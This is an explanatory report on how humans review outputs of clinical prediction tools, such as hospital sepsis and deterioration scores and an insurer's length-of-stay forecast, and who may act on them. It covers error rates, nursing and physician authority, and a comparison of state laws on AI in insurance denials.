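# Human oversight of clinical prediction tools: who may act on a model's output, and under which professional and legal standards

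## How a prediction about a patient becomes a decision

A clinical prediction tool is software that turns a patient's data into a score, category or forecast, which someone uses when deciding on care or coverage. Hospitals use these tools to estimate which inpatients will get worse in the coming hours, which may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and how long each will stay. Health insurers use them to estimate how much care a member will need. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 American insurers, and 84% of those that responded used AI or machine learning for tasks that include reviewing requests for coverage, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

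Most rules that hospitals, insurers and lawmakers have written for these tools require a qualified person to check the output before anyone acts on it. How much that check can achieve depends on where it comes in the process. The model uses data to produce a score. If the score crosses a set threshold, the software issues an alert or a recommendation. A person looks at it, and then someone acts or decides not to.

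### A deterioration score on a hospital ward

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic Systems' electronic health record. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe how Stanford Hospital used it. Every 15 minutes, the software uses 31 measures from the patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100. The model is an ordinal logistic regression, which weights each measure and converts the weighted sum into the risk that the patient will need a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside), move to intensive care, go into cardiac arrest or die in the hospital.

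The tool produced a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day for each patient, which was more than anyone could read. Stanford therefore set a threshold of 65, the score at which the tool would raise an alert. When a patient reached it, the software alerted that patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet briefly, work through a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps. The instructions did not require them to take any of those steps. If the two agreed that the patient was fine and carried on, that would be an override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's output. Only about 8% of the patients in the study ever reached 65, so the tool prompted no human check for the other 92%.

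At other hospitals, an alert passes through more people before it reaches the bedside. Kaiser Permanente Northern California runs its own score, the Advance Alert Monitor, in 21 hospitals. Its inputs include laboratory values such as lactate and sodium, vital signs, age, the season and the time of day, according to Kaiser Permanente. The software scans records hourly and predicts 12 hours ahead. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes what happens after an alert. A nurse working remotely sees it first on a dashboard and reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, the remote nurse calls a rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital, who has three hours to assess the patient and consult the hospitalist, the physician who looks after patients on the ward. The hospitalist and the bedside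 nurse then work out a plan with the patient and family.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the same Epic score as Stanford but sends its alerts straight to the rapid response team, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Hospital administrators, who rarely see individual patients, set the threshold and decide who receives the alert and how many people are on duty to respond. At Kaiser, leaders moved the alerts from physicians and rapid response nurses to the remote nurses, funded 4.2 full-time nursing positions per hospital and set up a standing oversight committee. A nurse on a night shift cannot change these decisions before morning.

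### A forecast of days in a nursing facility

When an insurer uses a prediction, the resulting decision is about payment. In utilization review, the insurer assesses whether a service is medically necessary and therefore covered. Insurers call it prior authorization when it comes before the service, and concurrent review when the patient is already receiving care. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination.

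nH Predict is a much-disputed tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare coverage. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described the tool in a 2023 investigation, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. The software takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, and produces a six-page report that includes an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

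In a lawsuit over how the report is used next, patients allege that the tool took the place of physicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) is one party's account, but it describes the roles in unusual detail. According to the memorandum, a care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, works with the patient and the facility. The coordinator uses the forecast to help set dates for reviewing the stay, but makes the final decision on the schedule using their own clinical judgment. On the review date, the coordinator, who may not deny coverage, collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case upward.

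A medical director, who is a physician employed or contracted by the insurer, decides whether to deny coverage. NaviHealth has about 122 medical directors and some 1,500 coordinators who handle continuing stays. The company says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. They work mostly from records. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that the reviewing professionals at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, usually do not examine the patient.

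A case reported by Ross and Herman fits this description badly. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays. It stopped paying on day 17, when her medical notes recorded that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met the criteria. One case from 2019 cannot establish how medical directors work today, and naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations. But even by the company's account, the forecast matters before any physician opens the file, because it helps determine when someone first asks whether payment should end.

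### Counting the errors

Every tool of this kind misses some patients who develop the condition and raises alerts for some who do not. Three measures describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients who trigger an alert among those who develop the condition. Specificity is the share of patients who trigger no alert among those who do not develop it. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Machine learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

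Take a hospital with 10,000 admissions, of whom 5% develop the condition, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Develops the condition | Does not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 400 of the 500 patients who fall ill. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 patients who stay healthy, which produces 950 false alarms. Only 400 of the 1,350 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 30%. A nurse who answers these alerts will find nothing wrong about seven times in ten, even though the tool is performing as specified.

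The 30% share of correct alerts depends on how common the condition is at this hospital as well as on the tool. If 3% of admissions developed the condition instead of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 240 correct alerts out of 1,210, or about 20%. A 3% rate is realistic, since AHRQ reports that 3–4% of Kaiser admissions needed a transfer to intensive care.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 80%. The tool would then miss 50 patients instead of 100, but it would raise 950 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient caught. Stanford's choice of 65 shows how hard it can be to limit both errors. According to Gallo and colleagues, precision and recall were both 20% in the validation work behind that threshold. If those figures are accurate, four in five alerts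 were false, and the tool gave no alert for four in five of the events it was supposed to predict.

In the worked example, a perfect human reviewer would open all 1,350 alerts, dismiss the 950 false ones and confirm the 400 true ones. Sensitivity would still be 80%, because the 100 missed patients are among the 8,650 whom the tool did not flag, and the reviewer would have no reason to open their charts. If a reviewer wrongly dismissed one true alert in ten, the hospital would act on only 360 of the 500 cases, and sensitivity would fall to 72%. Reviewing only the alerts can therefore maintain or reduce sensitivity, but cannot raise it. To find the missed patients, the reviewer would have to read about 87 unflagged charts for each one.

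Nurses and physicians who see a patient every day may notice that something is wrong even when the tool misses it, but this depends on their continuing to look as carefully as they would without the tool. Failure to do so is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output against contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, illustrates the second of these errors with a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. It also describes the reverse problem, alert fatigue, in which a nurse who has seen dozens of false alarms dismisses each new one by reflex.

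Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, reserve "automation bias" for cases where the software makes an active recommendation, and propose "AI omission trust" for the habit of taking the absence of an alert as reassurance. They have not tested the idea on clinicians, but their reasoning points to a practical difficulty. If a physician follows a wrong alert, the record contains the alert, but if a physician relaxes because there was no alert, the record shows an ordinary human error that nobody has reason to connect with the software.

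With the insurer's forecasts, by contrast, a reviewer often does see the error that hurts the patient. A forecast of days has no sensitivity or specificity until someone turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will still need skilled care on the predicted discharge date. If the forecast is too long, the review may come late and the insurer pays for extra days. If it is too short, the review comes while the patient still needs care, and the company says a medical director must look at the case before coverage ends. The outcome then depends heavily on how seriously the reviewer looks. However, naviHealth also shares its forecasts with facilities and families for planning, and if a family arranges to take a patient home on a predicted date that is too early, there is no denial for anyone to review.

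### Checking the case and checking the tool

In case review, a person checks one output for one patient, before or after someone acts on it, as the remote nurse at Kaiser does. Tool oversight covers the tool as a whole. An institution, acting here through the oversight committee, tests, approves and monitors the tool, and can withdraw it.

The 100 missed patients show why a hospital needs both to review individual cases and to measure a tool's performance across all patients. Staff can discover that the tool misses one case in five only by listing every patient who deteriorated and checking the list against the alerts. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current practice relies far too much on case review. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarizes his argument that clinicians mostly play a corrective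 role, catching errors, adjusting for the particular situation and looking out for bias, and that most have neither the time nor the expertise for it. He wants regulators and hospitals to test tools on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight. Case review is still necessary because a tool with excellent average figures can be wrong about a particular patient, and only someone who knows that patient is in a position to say so.

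### The argument for human review

The case for putting a person between the prediction and the decision is seldom written out in full. It needs five premises:

1. The right person decides, meaning someone with the training and the authority that the decision calls for.
2. That person really judges the case and does not merely sign off on the output.
3. People who judge a case notice when the output is wrong.
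4. In daily practice they can act on what they notice.
5. When the check fails, someone answers for the harm.

If all five premises hold, human review gives patients real protection against the errors that reach a reviewer. The following sections test each premise. *Beyond Automation* gives a similar list of what a clinician needs to supervise a system meaningfully: enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it.

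Reviewers correct an error only when all four of the first premises hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If each premise holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, reviewers would correct about 66% of the errors they review (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). More than 300 of the 950 false alarms in the example would go uncorrected.

The fifth premise works differently. Holding someone responsible does not catch an error in the current case, though it may give people a reason to take care in the next one. It also depends on the other four premises. Limongi objects to placing all liability on the professional who "should have verified" an output when the system never gave that person a real chance to verify it.

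## Who may act on a score inside a hospital

The first premise of the argument for human review is that the right person decides. In a hospital, this depends on who has authority to act, which is the right under the law and the hospital's rules to order or carry out a particular step for a particular patient. Authority is different from access, which is the ability to see the score, and from responsibility, which is the duty to answer for the result. Different people often hold authority, access and responsibility. For example, a nurse may see a score rise overnight but lack the authority to order an antibiotic, while the physician who has that authority may not see the score.

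### Licenses, bylaws and standing orders

Authority to act on a score starts with a state license. Each license permits a set of acts, called its scope of practice. Physicians may diagnose and prescribe. Registered nurses assess patients and carry out orders, and they generally need someone else's order to give a drug. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants fall in between, and states differ on how much they may do alone. Software has no license, and some legislatures want to prevent it from getting one. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Delaware's HB 191 prohibits any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* reports that Oregon forbids chatbots to use the title "nurse".

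To give orders in a hospital, a person needs a license and must also meet the hospital's own rules on who may order what. The medical staff, meaning the physicians and other practitioners whom the hospital allows to practice there, sets these rules in its bylaws and policies. Medicare requires participating hospitals to have such rules. For outpatient services, the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.54* (2015) requires the person giving the order to be responsible for the patient's care, hold a license in the state, act within their scope of practice, and have authorization under state law and the medical staff's policies. Hospital committees can rely on state agencies to vouch for a physician's competence, but OR Manager (2025), summarizing a JAMA article, notes that no agency does this for AI.

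CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, confirmed in a letter on hospital orders that a physician may delegate tasks, including writing orders, to qualified staff such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as far as state law allows. The rule covers only qualified staff, so it does not let a physician delegate an order to a score.

A standing order goes further by letting a nurse start certain tests or treatments when a patient meets criteria approved in advance, before any physician has reviewed the case. The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) gave hospitals the flexibility to use standing orders and required the medical staff, nursing and pharmacy to approve them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.24* (2020), the hospital must also show that each order follows nationally recognized,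 evidence-based guidelines, and must review it regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must sign the order promptly after the nurse acts. The criteria must be specific, and the hospital may not use a standing order to require nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice.

Under one American hospital's 2015 sepsis protocol, when a patient reached 5 on an early warning score, the nurse could order two lactate tests four hours apart, two blood cultures and vital signs every two hours. The protocol also required a conversation with a senior resident or attending physician within 30 minutes about fluids, antibiotics or other treatment.

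Whether a prediction tool changes anyone's authority depends on what its alert triggers. An alert that opens a menu of tests for a physician to sign gives nobody new authority, but one that lets a nurse draw blood at once creates a standing order, and all the conditions for standing orders apply. The score then replaces criteria such as a fever or a fast pulse, so whoever sets the threshold decides which patients a nurse may test or treat without asking. Using a score also makes it harder to show that the order follows national guidelines. A hospital can find guidelines that support a lactate test for suspected sepsis, but it would struggle to find one that endorses a score of 65 on a particular vendor's scale.

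### One alert at Duke

Duke University Hospital designed its sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, to alert nurses without giving them authority to treat. The tool went live in the emergency department on November 5, 2018. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains why the team did not send the alerts straight to physicians. An earlier warning system had done so, and for some high-risk patients it produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day. Staff canceled 86% of the notifications.

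Sepsis Watch instead sends its output to a rapid response nurse, who monitors the emergency department remotely on a tablet while covering other duties around the hospital. Patients with a risk score above 60% appear on red cards, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear on black ones. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that on an average day about 7 patients were at high risk and about 14 met the criteria. The positive predictive value at the 60% threshold was 20%, so perhaps one or two of the seven red cards would have been correct. Reading a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would therefore have overstated the risk at least threefold.

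In the original workflow, the nurse telephoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's emergency care, about every red or black card. The team had made clear that the nurse could not independently diagnose or treat sepsis. If the attending agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. Emergency department staff ordered and gave all of them. If the attending disagreed, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. A separate list held patients who needed further evaluation.

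Duke's governance committee tracked how long patients waited on the first list, but neither account of the workflow gives a deadline for the call. Kaiser, by comparison, gives its rapid response nurses three hours to assess a patient. One Duke nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation.

Overriding the tool left less documentation than agreeing with it. When the attending confirmed the tool's assessment of a patient, the nurse wrote a standard note in the medical record. When the attending dismissed it, Sendak and colleagues mention only the patient's move to another list in the app and a comment of up to 80 characters, later 200. A study of how often physicians were right to overrule the model would have to start from those comments.

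### The nurses' side of the call

The nurses could see the Sepsis Watch score but had no authority to treat. The emergency physicians who could treat did not see the screen, so they relied on the nurses' phone calls. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians a few months after the launch. Nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also read each patient's chart before calling so that they could answer questions, which the design team had not planned. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* and argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses asked physicians how they were doing to judge their mood.

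Physicians often asked why the model had flagged a particular patient, but reading the chart did not reveal the reason. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the Duke nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Physicians also had complaints. One told Sandhu that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later, which suggested that the model's score reflected a suspicion the physician already had. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them. Duke later dropped the required call for patients whom the physician had already started treating or clearly ruled out.

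When a physician said no, the nurses generally did not pursue the matter. One told Sandhu, "I don't try to argue with them," and explained that the physician knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with physicians who did not know the nurses or their work. This deference is reasonable, because someone at the bedside has information that a remote reader lacks, but it means that a physician's mistaken dismissal could easily go unchallenged.

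The accounts come from 15 volunteers at one hospital. Four had helped design the program, and several of the researchers were named inventors of the model. Those ties would tend to make the accounts more favorable, so the complaints deserve some weight.

Duke formally meets the first premise, because a licensed physician responsible for the patient makes every treatment decision. But the nurses also had considerable influence over timing. Some waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the early warning the model was meant to provide. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, argues that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard only if people with the relevant expertise have power at the right points in the system. Duke's nurses had relevant expertise but little formal power. *Impact of a deep learning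 sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach at the University of California San Diego, where an alert in the health record is addressed to nurses.

### What policies and state laws add

Hospitals have begun to write policies for AI as a whole. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) took effect on February 1, 2025, across eight New York hospitals and a group of faculty practices, to guide "responsible, ethical, and effective" use. A policy that broad can hardly specify how soon a nurse must call about one patient's score. Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) adds modules to a core policy because some uses may need more specific safeguards, documentation and oversight. One module covers predictive alerts, including sepsis models, deterioration alerts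 and readmission risk. A hospital that adopts only the core policy would still have to write the rules that matter most at the bedside: who takes the alert, how fast, and what they may order.

State law deals more directly with the individual clinician. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within the scope of their license "regardless of the use of artificial intelligence" and no other law prohibits the use. They must also review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use the technology. The law counts as a practitioner anyone with a license or other authorization to provide health care, including nurses.

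As introduced, the bill imposed a broader duty, under which a practitioner "shall review all information obtained through the artificial intelligence process" to ensure its accuracy, according to the Texas Legislature. A House amendment replaced this with the conditional permission. A sepsis score is information from an AI process, but it is less clear that a score is a "record". The final wording fits a drafted clinical note better, and a clinician might comply by checking the notes without questioning the score. The original duty would have been nearly impossible to perform for a forecast, though, because nobody can confirm at noon that a prediction about four o'clock is accurate. A nurse could still check whether the inputs are right and whether the patient looks ill.

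Texas can seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and regulators may suspend or revoke a license after three or more violations. House Bill 149, a second Texas law, also requires providers to inform patients about AI systems, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

Other recent rules focus on mental health. Silverboard and colleagues report that a Maine law of April 2026 bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions, and that from January 2027 Arizona will require behavioral health professionals to obtain informed consent before providing services that involve AI. Neither rule is likely to affect the use of a deterioration score on a medical ward.

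### When a nurse disagrees with the protocol

Suppose a sepsis score triggers a standing order for rapid intravenous fluids, and the patient is on dialysis. The nurse fears that the fluid will collect in the patient's lungs because the kidneys cannot clear it. Medicare's conditions require that a standing order be medically appropriate for the particular patient and that the responsible physician be free to change or cancel it. The nurse can therefore hold the fluids and call the physician. But the nurse cannot order a different treatment, and if the physician confirms the fluids, the nurse must give them or take the dispute to a supervisor.

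Nurses' organizations argue that nurses need the freedom to take that first step. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics treats technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill, never a replacement, and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system fails. Holding nurses accountable in this way would be unfair if they were not free to depart from the system's recommendations. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, goes further and warns that employers use algorithms to displace nurses' judgment and to justify lower staffing.

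Hospital managers can reply that leaving treatment to individual judgment has also harmed patients. In the months before Sepsis Watch, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Duke's clinicians thought most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up, which a protocol is well suited to fix. If every nurse could set the protocol aside without explanation, the hospital would lose much of that benefit.

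The two positions are compatible if a nurse may pause a protocol by calling a named physician within a set time and recording the reason. People still disagree about how often nurses are right to depart from a protocol, and a hospital can only find out if it keeps those reasons and follows up the patients. The usual measurements track adherence instead. Duke's weekly reports, for example, tracked how many patients received each item of sepsis treatment on time. In a report like that, fluids withheld for a good reason can look the same as fluids forgotten.

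### A mortality score and a conversation

Some tools estimate a patient's risk of dying within months and prompt a clinician to ask about the patient's wishes for end-of-life care. Physicians, nurses and social workers may all ask without an order. Decisions to limit treatment have stricter requirements. Whatever the score, an order not to attempt resuscitation must come from an authorized practitioner and ordinarily needs the agreement of the patient or someone who speaks for them.

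The threshold can be lower here than for a drug. Even if most flagged patients will live for years, asking them what matters to them probably does little harm, and many people benefit from the question at any age. Announcing a poor prognosis because of the score could do great harm, especially if the clinician cannot explain where the number came from. Patients might reasonably want to know that a prediction prompted the conversation. It is uncertain whether the Texas disclosure duty would apply, because a forecast of death is not clearly a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation.

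### Predictions that administrators act on

Administrators use predictions to fill appointment slots, assign beds and plan discharges, often with no clinician involved. These tasks do not require a health care license because they do not involve ordering care. The Texas law does not apply to them either, since it governs practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes.

Such a decision can still affect care. Suppose a clinic overbooks by putting two patients in the same slot because a model gives each a 50% chance of missing the appointment. If they decide independently, at least one comes 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the clinic had booked only one. But a patient who does turn up has a 50% chance of finding the other one there, and so of waiting or getting a rushed visit. Patients with a good attendance record get a slot to themselves. The waits and rushed visits therefore fall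 on patients who keep their appointments but resemble people who do not. If a lack of transport or an inflexible job explains the missed visits, those affected are the people who already find care hardest to reach.

Managers have good reason to use these predictions. Another patient could have used an appointment slot that goes empty, and a bed that staff expect to be free by noon can shorten someone's wait in the emergency department. According to the San Antonio Report, the aims of one San Antonio hospital system's AI policy include reducing hospitalizations through predictive analysis, reducing administrative work and supporting clinical judgment. Asking a physician to approve every double booking would take up clinical time with little benefit, since the physician knows no more than the scheduler about who will turn up.

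A 2026 resolution from a section of the AMA, the largest American physicians' association, cites the view that clinicians should take part in decisions when algorithms may affect access to care. Taken literally, this covers overbooking, though clinicians could contribute more by helping to set the rules than by reviewing each appointment. For example, they might insist that the clinic offer a reminder call or a ride to patients who are likely to miss an appointment before it double-books them, or that it never double-book patients who need urgent follow-up.

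Discharge predictions can put pressure on clinical decisions. A bed manager may plan around a forecast that a patient will leave on Tuesday, but only an authorized practitioner may discharge the patient. If the manager has already promised the bed to someone waiting in the emergency department, the physician still has the authority to keep the patient until Wednesday but must now justify the extra night. A hospital can reduce this pressure by having the treating team confirm the date before anyone promises the bed.

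## Who may refuse coverage when an insurer uses a prediction

Under most rules, an insurer may let a nurse or software approve a request for care, but only a qualified clinician may refuse one as not medically necessary. This restriction predates the current debate about AI. A bill from the Minnesota Legislature would add a definition of AI to a statute under which only a physician may deny a request for clinical reasons. The physician must be licensed in Minnesota and have a specialty similar to that of the doctors who typically treat the condition.

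The rules treat approvals and denials differently because a mistaken approval costs the insurer, and eventually the people who pay premiums, money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. Someone who is seriously ill may not have the energy to appeal. Since no clinician has to review approvals, an insurer could pay for a lot of useless care without noticing, but legislators have evidently judged this a smaller problem than mistaken denials.

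The protection usually applies only to refusals based on medical necessity. KFF notes that the state laws on AI do not necessarily apply to administrative refusals, such as a decision that the plan excludes a service. Software can often still issue these refusals without a clinician.

### How naviHealth divides the work

At naviHealth, too, care coordinators may approve coverage but only medical directors may deny it, according to UnitedHealth Group's court filing of February 2026. The filing lists about 2,000 coordinators, 460 of them on prior authorization, and about 122 medical directors. With about 16 coordinators for each medical director, the coordinators presumably settle most cases themselves.

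For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, the medical director must apply Medicare's own test. Among other things, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, be able to get it only in such a facility. A patient who needs therapy only twice a week, or who could have it at home, does not qualify. Whether a patient can manage at home depends partly on whether there are stairs and whether a spouse can help, and a physician who works from records relies on the facility's staff to have written this down.

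New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. Physicians who specialize in each type of facility teach them, and they practice applying Medicare's criteria under supervision. The company maintains that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict, in which case they would not need to learn how often its forecasts are wrong. But the medical director in Frances Walter's case evidently saw a forecast, and a director who sees one would need that information.

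The coordinators have more influence than their formal powers suggest, because a patient can be denied coverage for lack of medical necessity only if a coordinator refers the case to a medical director. The company says coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, though they still use it for continuing stays.

### Eight state laws, compared

Many states have now written the human reviewer's role into law, often with little opposition. Washington's bill passed 49–0 in the Senate and 94–0 in the House. The laws are broadly similar, but differences in their wording could decide a case.

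California's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer.

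California also requires the software to use the patient's own history and prohibits it from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". This would stop an insurer from applying the same average length of stay to everyone with a hip fracture, but it permits comparison with past patients. A forecast like nH Predict's would probably comply, because it starts from the patient's own details.

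Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives the reviewer almost the same duties as California does but limits AI less strictly, prohibiting its use as the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. Iowa's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do an initial review, provided it is not the "sole basis" for an adverse decision. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) prohibits denials based "solely" on AI output without a competent professional's review and approval.

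Two states regulate the reviewer's reasoning instead. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The act does not mention AI, so the duty also applies when the recommendation comes from a nurse. Utah's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses nearly the same words but does not require a physician for the first denial. The reviewer must know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does, and consulting a specialist apparently removes the duty to exercise independent judgment.

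The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) mostly regulates the order of review and denial. Software may not issue a denial until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer participates", and the software may not supersede that peer's judgment. The peer does not have to make the decision. Read literally, the bill lets the software issue the denial after the review.

As written, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* is the strictest of the eight. It bars an insurer's reviewing organization from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", but exempts administrative support and fraud detection.

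Legislators seem to have chosen these words with some care, judging by earlier drafts. The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature barred AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial, while another version would have stopped software from even suggesting a denial or assisting with one. The final text falls between the two. An earlier draft from the Arizona Legislature prohibited any use of AI to deny care on medical grounds, but the sponsors ended up with a law about medical directors. The Georgia General Assembly dropped "sole basis" from the operative text, although the bill's title still describes it that way, as does Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

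| Law | Who decides on a denial | What the reviewer must consider | Limit on software | Disclosure | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | May not deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity | Written policies on AI, available to the public on request; denial notice gives the provider the reviewer's name and telephone number | January 1, 2025 |
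| Texas SB 815 | Not named in the act | Not specified | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Reasons, clinical basis and source of screening criteria; nothing specific to AI | Plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Same three items as California | Not the "sole means" | Reviewer's credentials and specialty; share of denials aided by AI, to the regulator | June 11, 2026 |
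| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Not specified; independent medical judgment | No mention of AI; no sole reliance on another source's recommendations | None | After June 30, 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | From 2027, a physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Not specified for the first denial | Not the "sole basis" | Signed reasons and reviewer's qualifications; nothing specific to AI | July 1, 2026; reviewer rules January 1, 2027 |
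| Colorado HB26-1139 | Competent licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional | Plan's terms of coverage; clinical material not specified | No denial "solely" on AI output | To regulators: where the insurer uses AI and who reviews | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Not specified | No denial before that review | None | January 1, 2027 |
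| Utah SB 319 | Person who knows the condition or consults a specialist; physician on appeal, or a pharmacist for drugs | Not specified; independent medical judgment | No sole reliance on another source's recommendations | Use of AI, to the public, regulator, network providers and members | January 1, 2027 |

Iowa requires a reviewer in a similar specialty only for requests made from January 1, 2027, although National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives July 1, 2026, as the effective date for the whole law. Before 2027, Iowa's new AI provision does not specify who must make the decision.

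The laws also need to define refusal broadly, because an insurer could otherwise let software "approve" something cheaper than the doctor requested. California's rule therefore covers modifications and delays. Iowa's covers a "downgrade", which includes moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue. In Washington, approving a less intensive service counts as an adverse decision that the patient can appeal.

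Some disclosure rules are much more useful than others. Utah requires insurers to give notice that they use AI somewhere in their process, but a patient learns very little from this about a particular denial. California requires a name and telephone number, which at least give the treating doctor someone to contact to dispute a denial. Washington's rule is more ambitious. According to National Law Review, insurers there must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that were aided by AI. That figure will depend on what each insurer counts as aid, so an insurer that interprets the word narrowly will look better than one that answers candidly.

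### A denial signed from a summary

Suppose a nursing facility asks an insurer to cover two more weeks for a man recovering from a stroke. The insurer's software reads 200 pages of records and produces a half-page summary. According to the summary, he walks 150 feet with a walker, his wife is at home, and he no longer needs daily skilled care. The summary omits a nurse's note that he choked on his food twice that week. A physician employed by the insurer reads the summary, finds it persuasive and signs the denial.

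Iowa's wording leaves it unclear whether AI was the "sole basis" for this decision. The insurer can argue that the basis was the physician's judgment, and the patient's lawyer can reply that everything the physician judged came from the software. In Colorado, the denial would probably be lawful because a competent professional reviewed and approved it, as long as someone also checked the terms of the plan. Georgia's law would be even easier to satisfy, since a clinical peer took part.

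The insurer would have more difficulty in California and Washington, where the reviewer must consider the patient's clinical history. It would have to argue that reading a summary is enough. A court might accept that argument if the summary were accurate, but it would be strange to accept it if the summary left out the choking.

In Arizona and Utah, a single clause in the software's summary may determine whether the physician breaks the rule by denying the man coverage when nobody has read the nurse's note. If the summary includes a statement that the man no longer needs skilled care, the physician has relied solely on another source's recommendation, which the rule prohibits. Without that statement, the software has made no recommendation, and the physician has drawn a conclusion from facts that the software selected.

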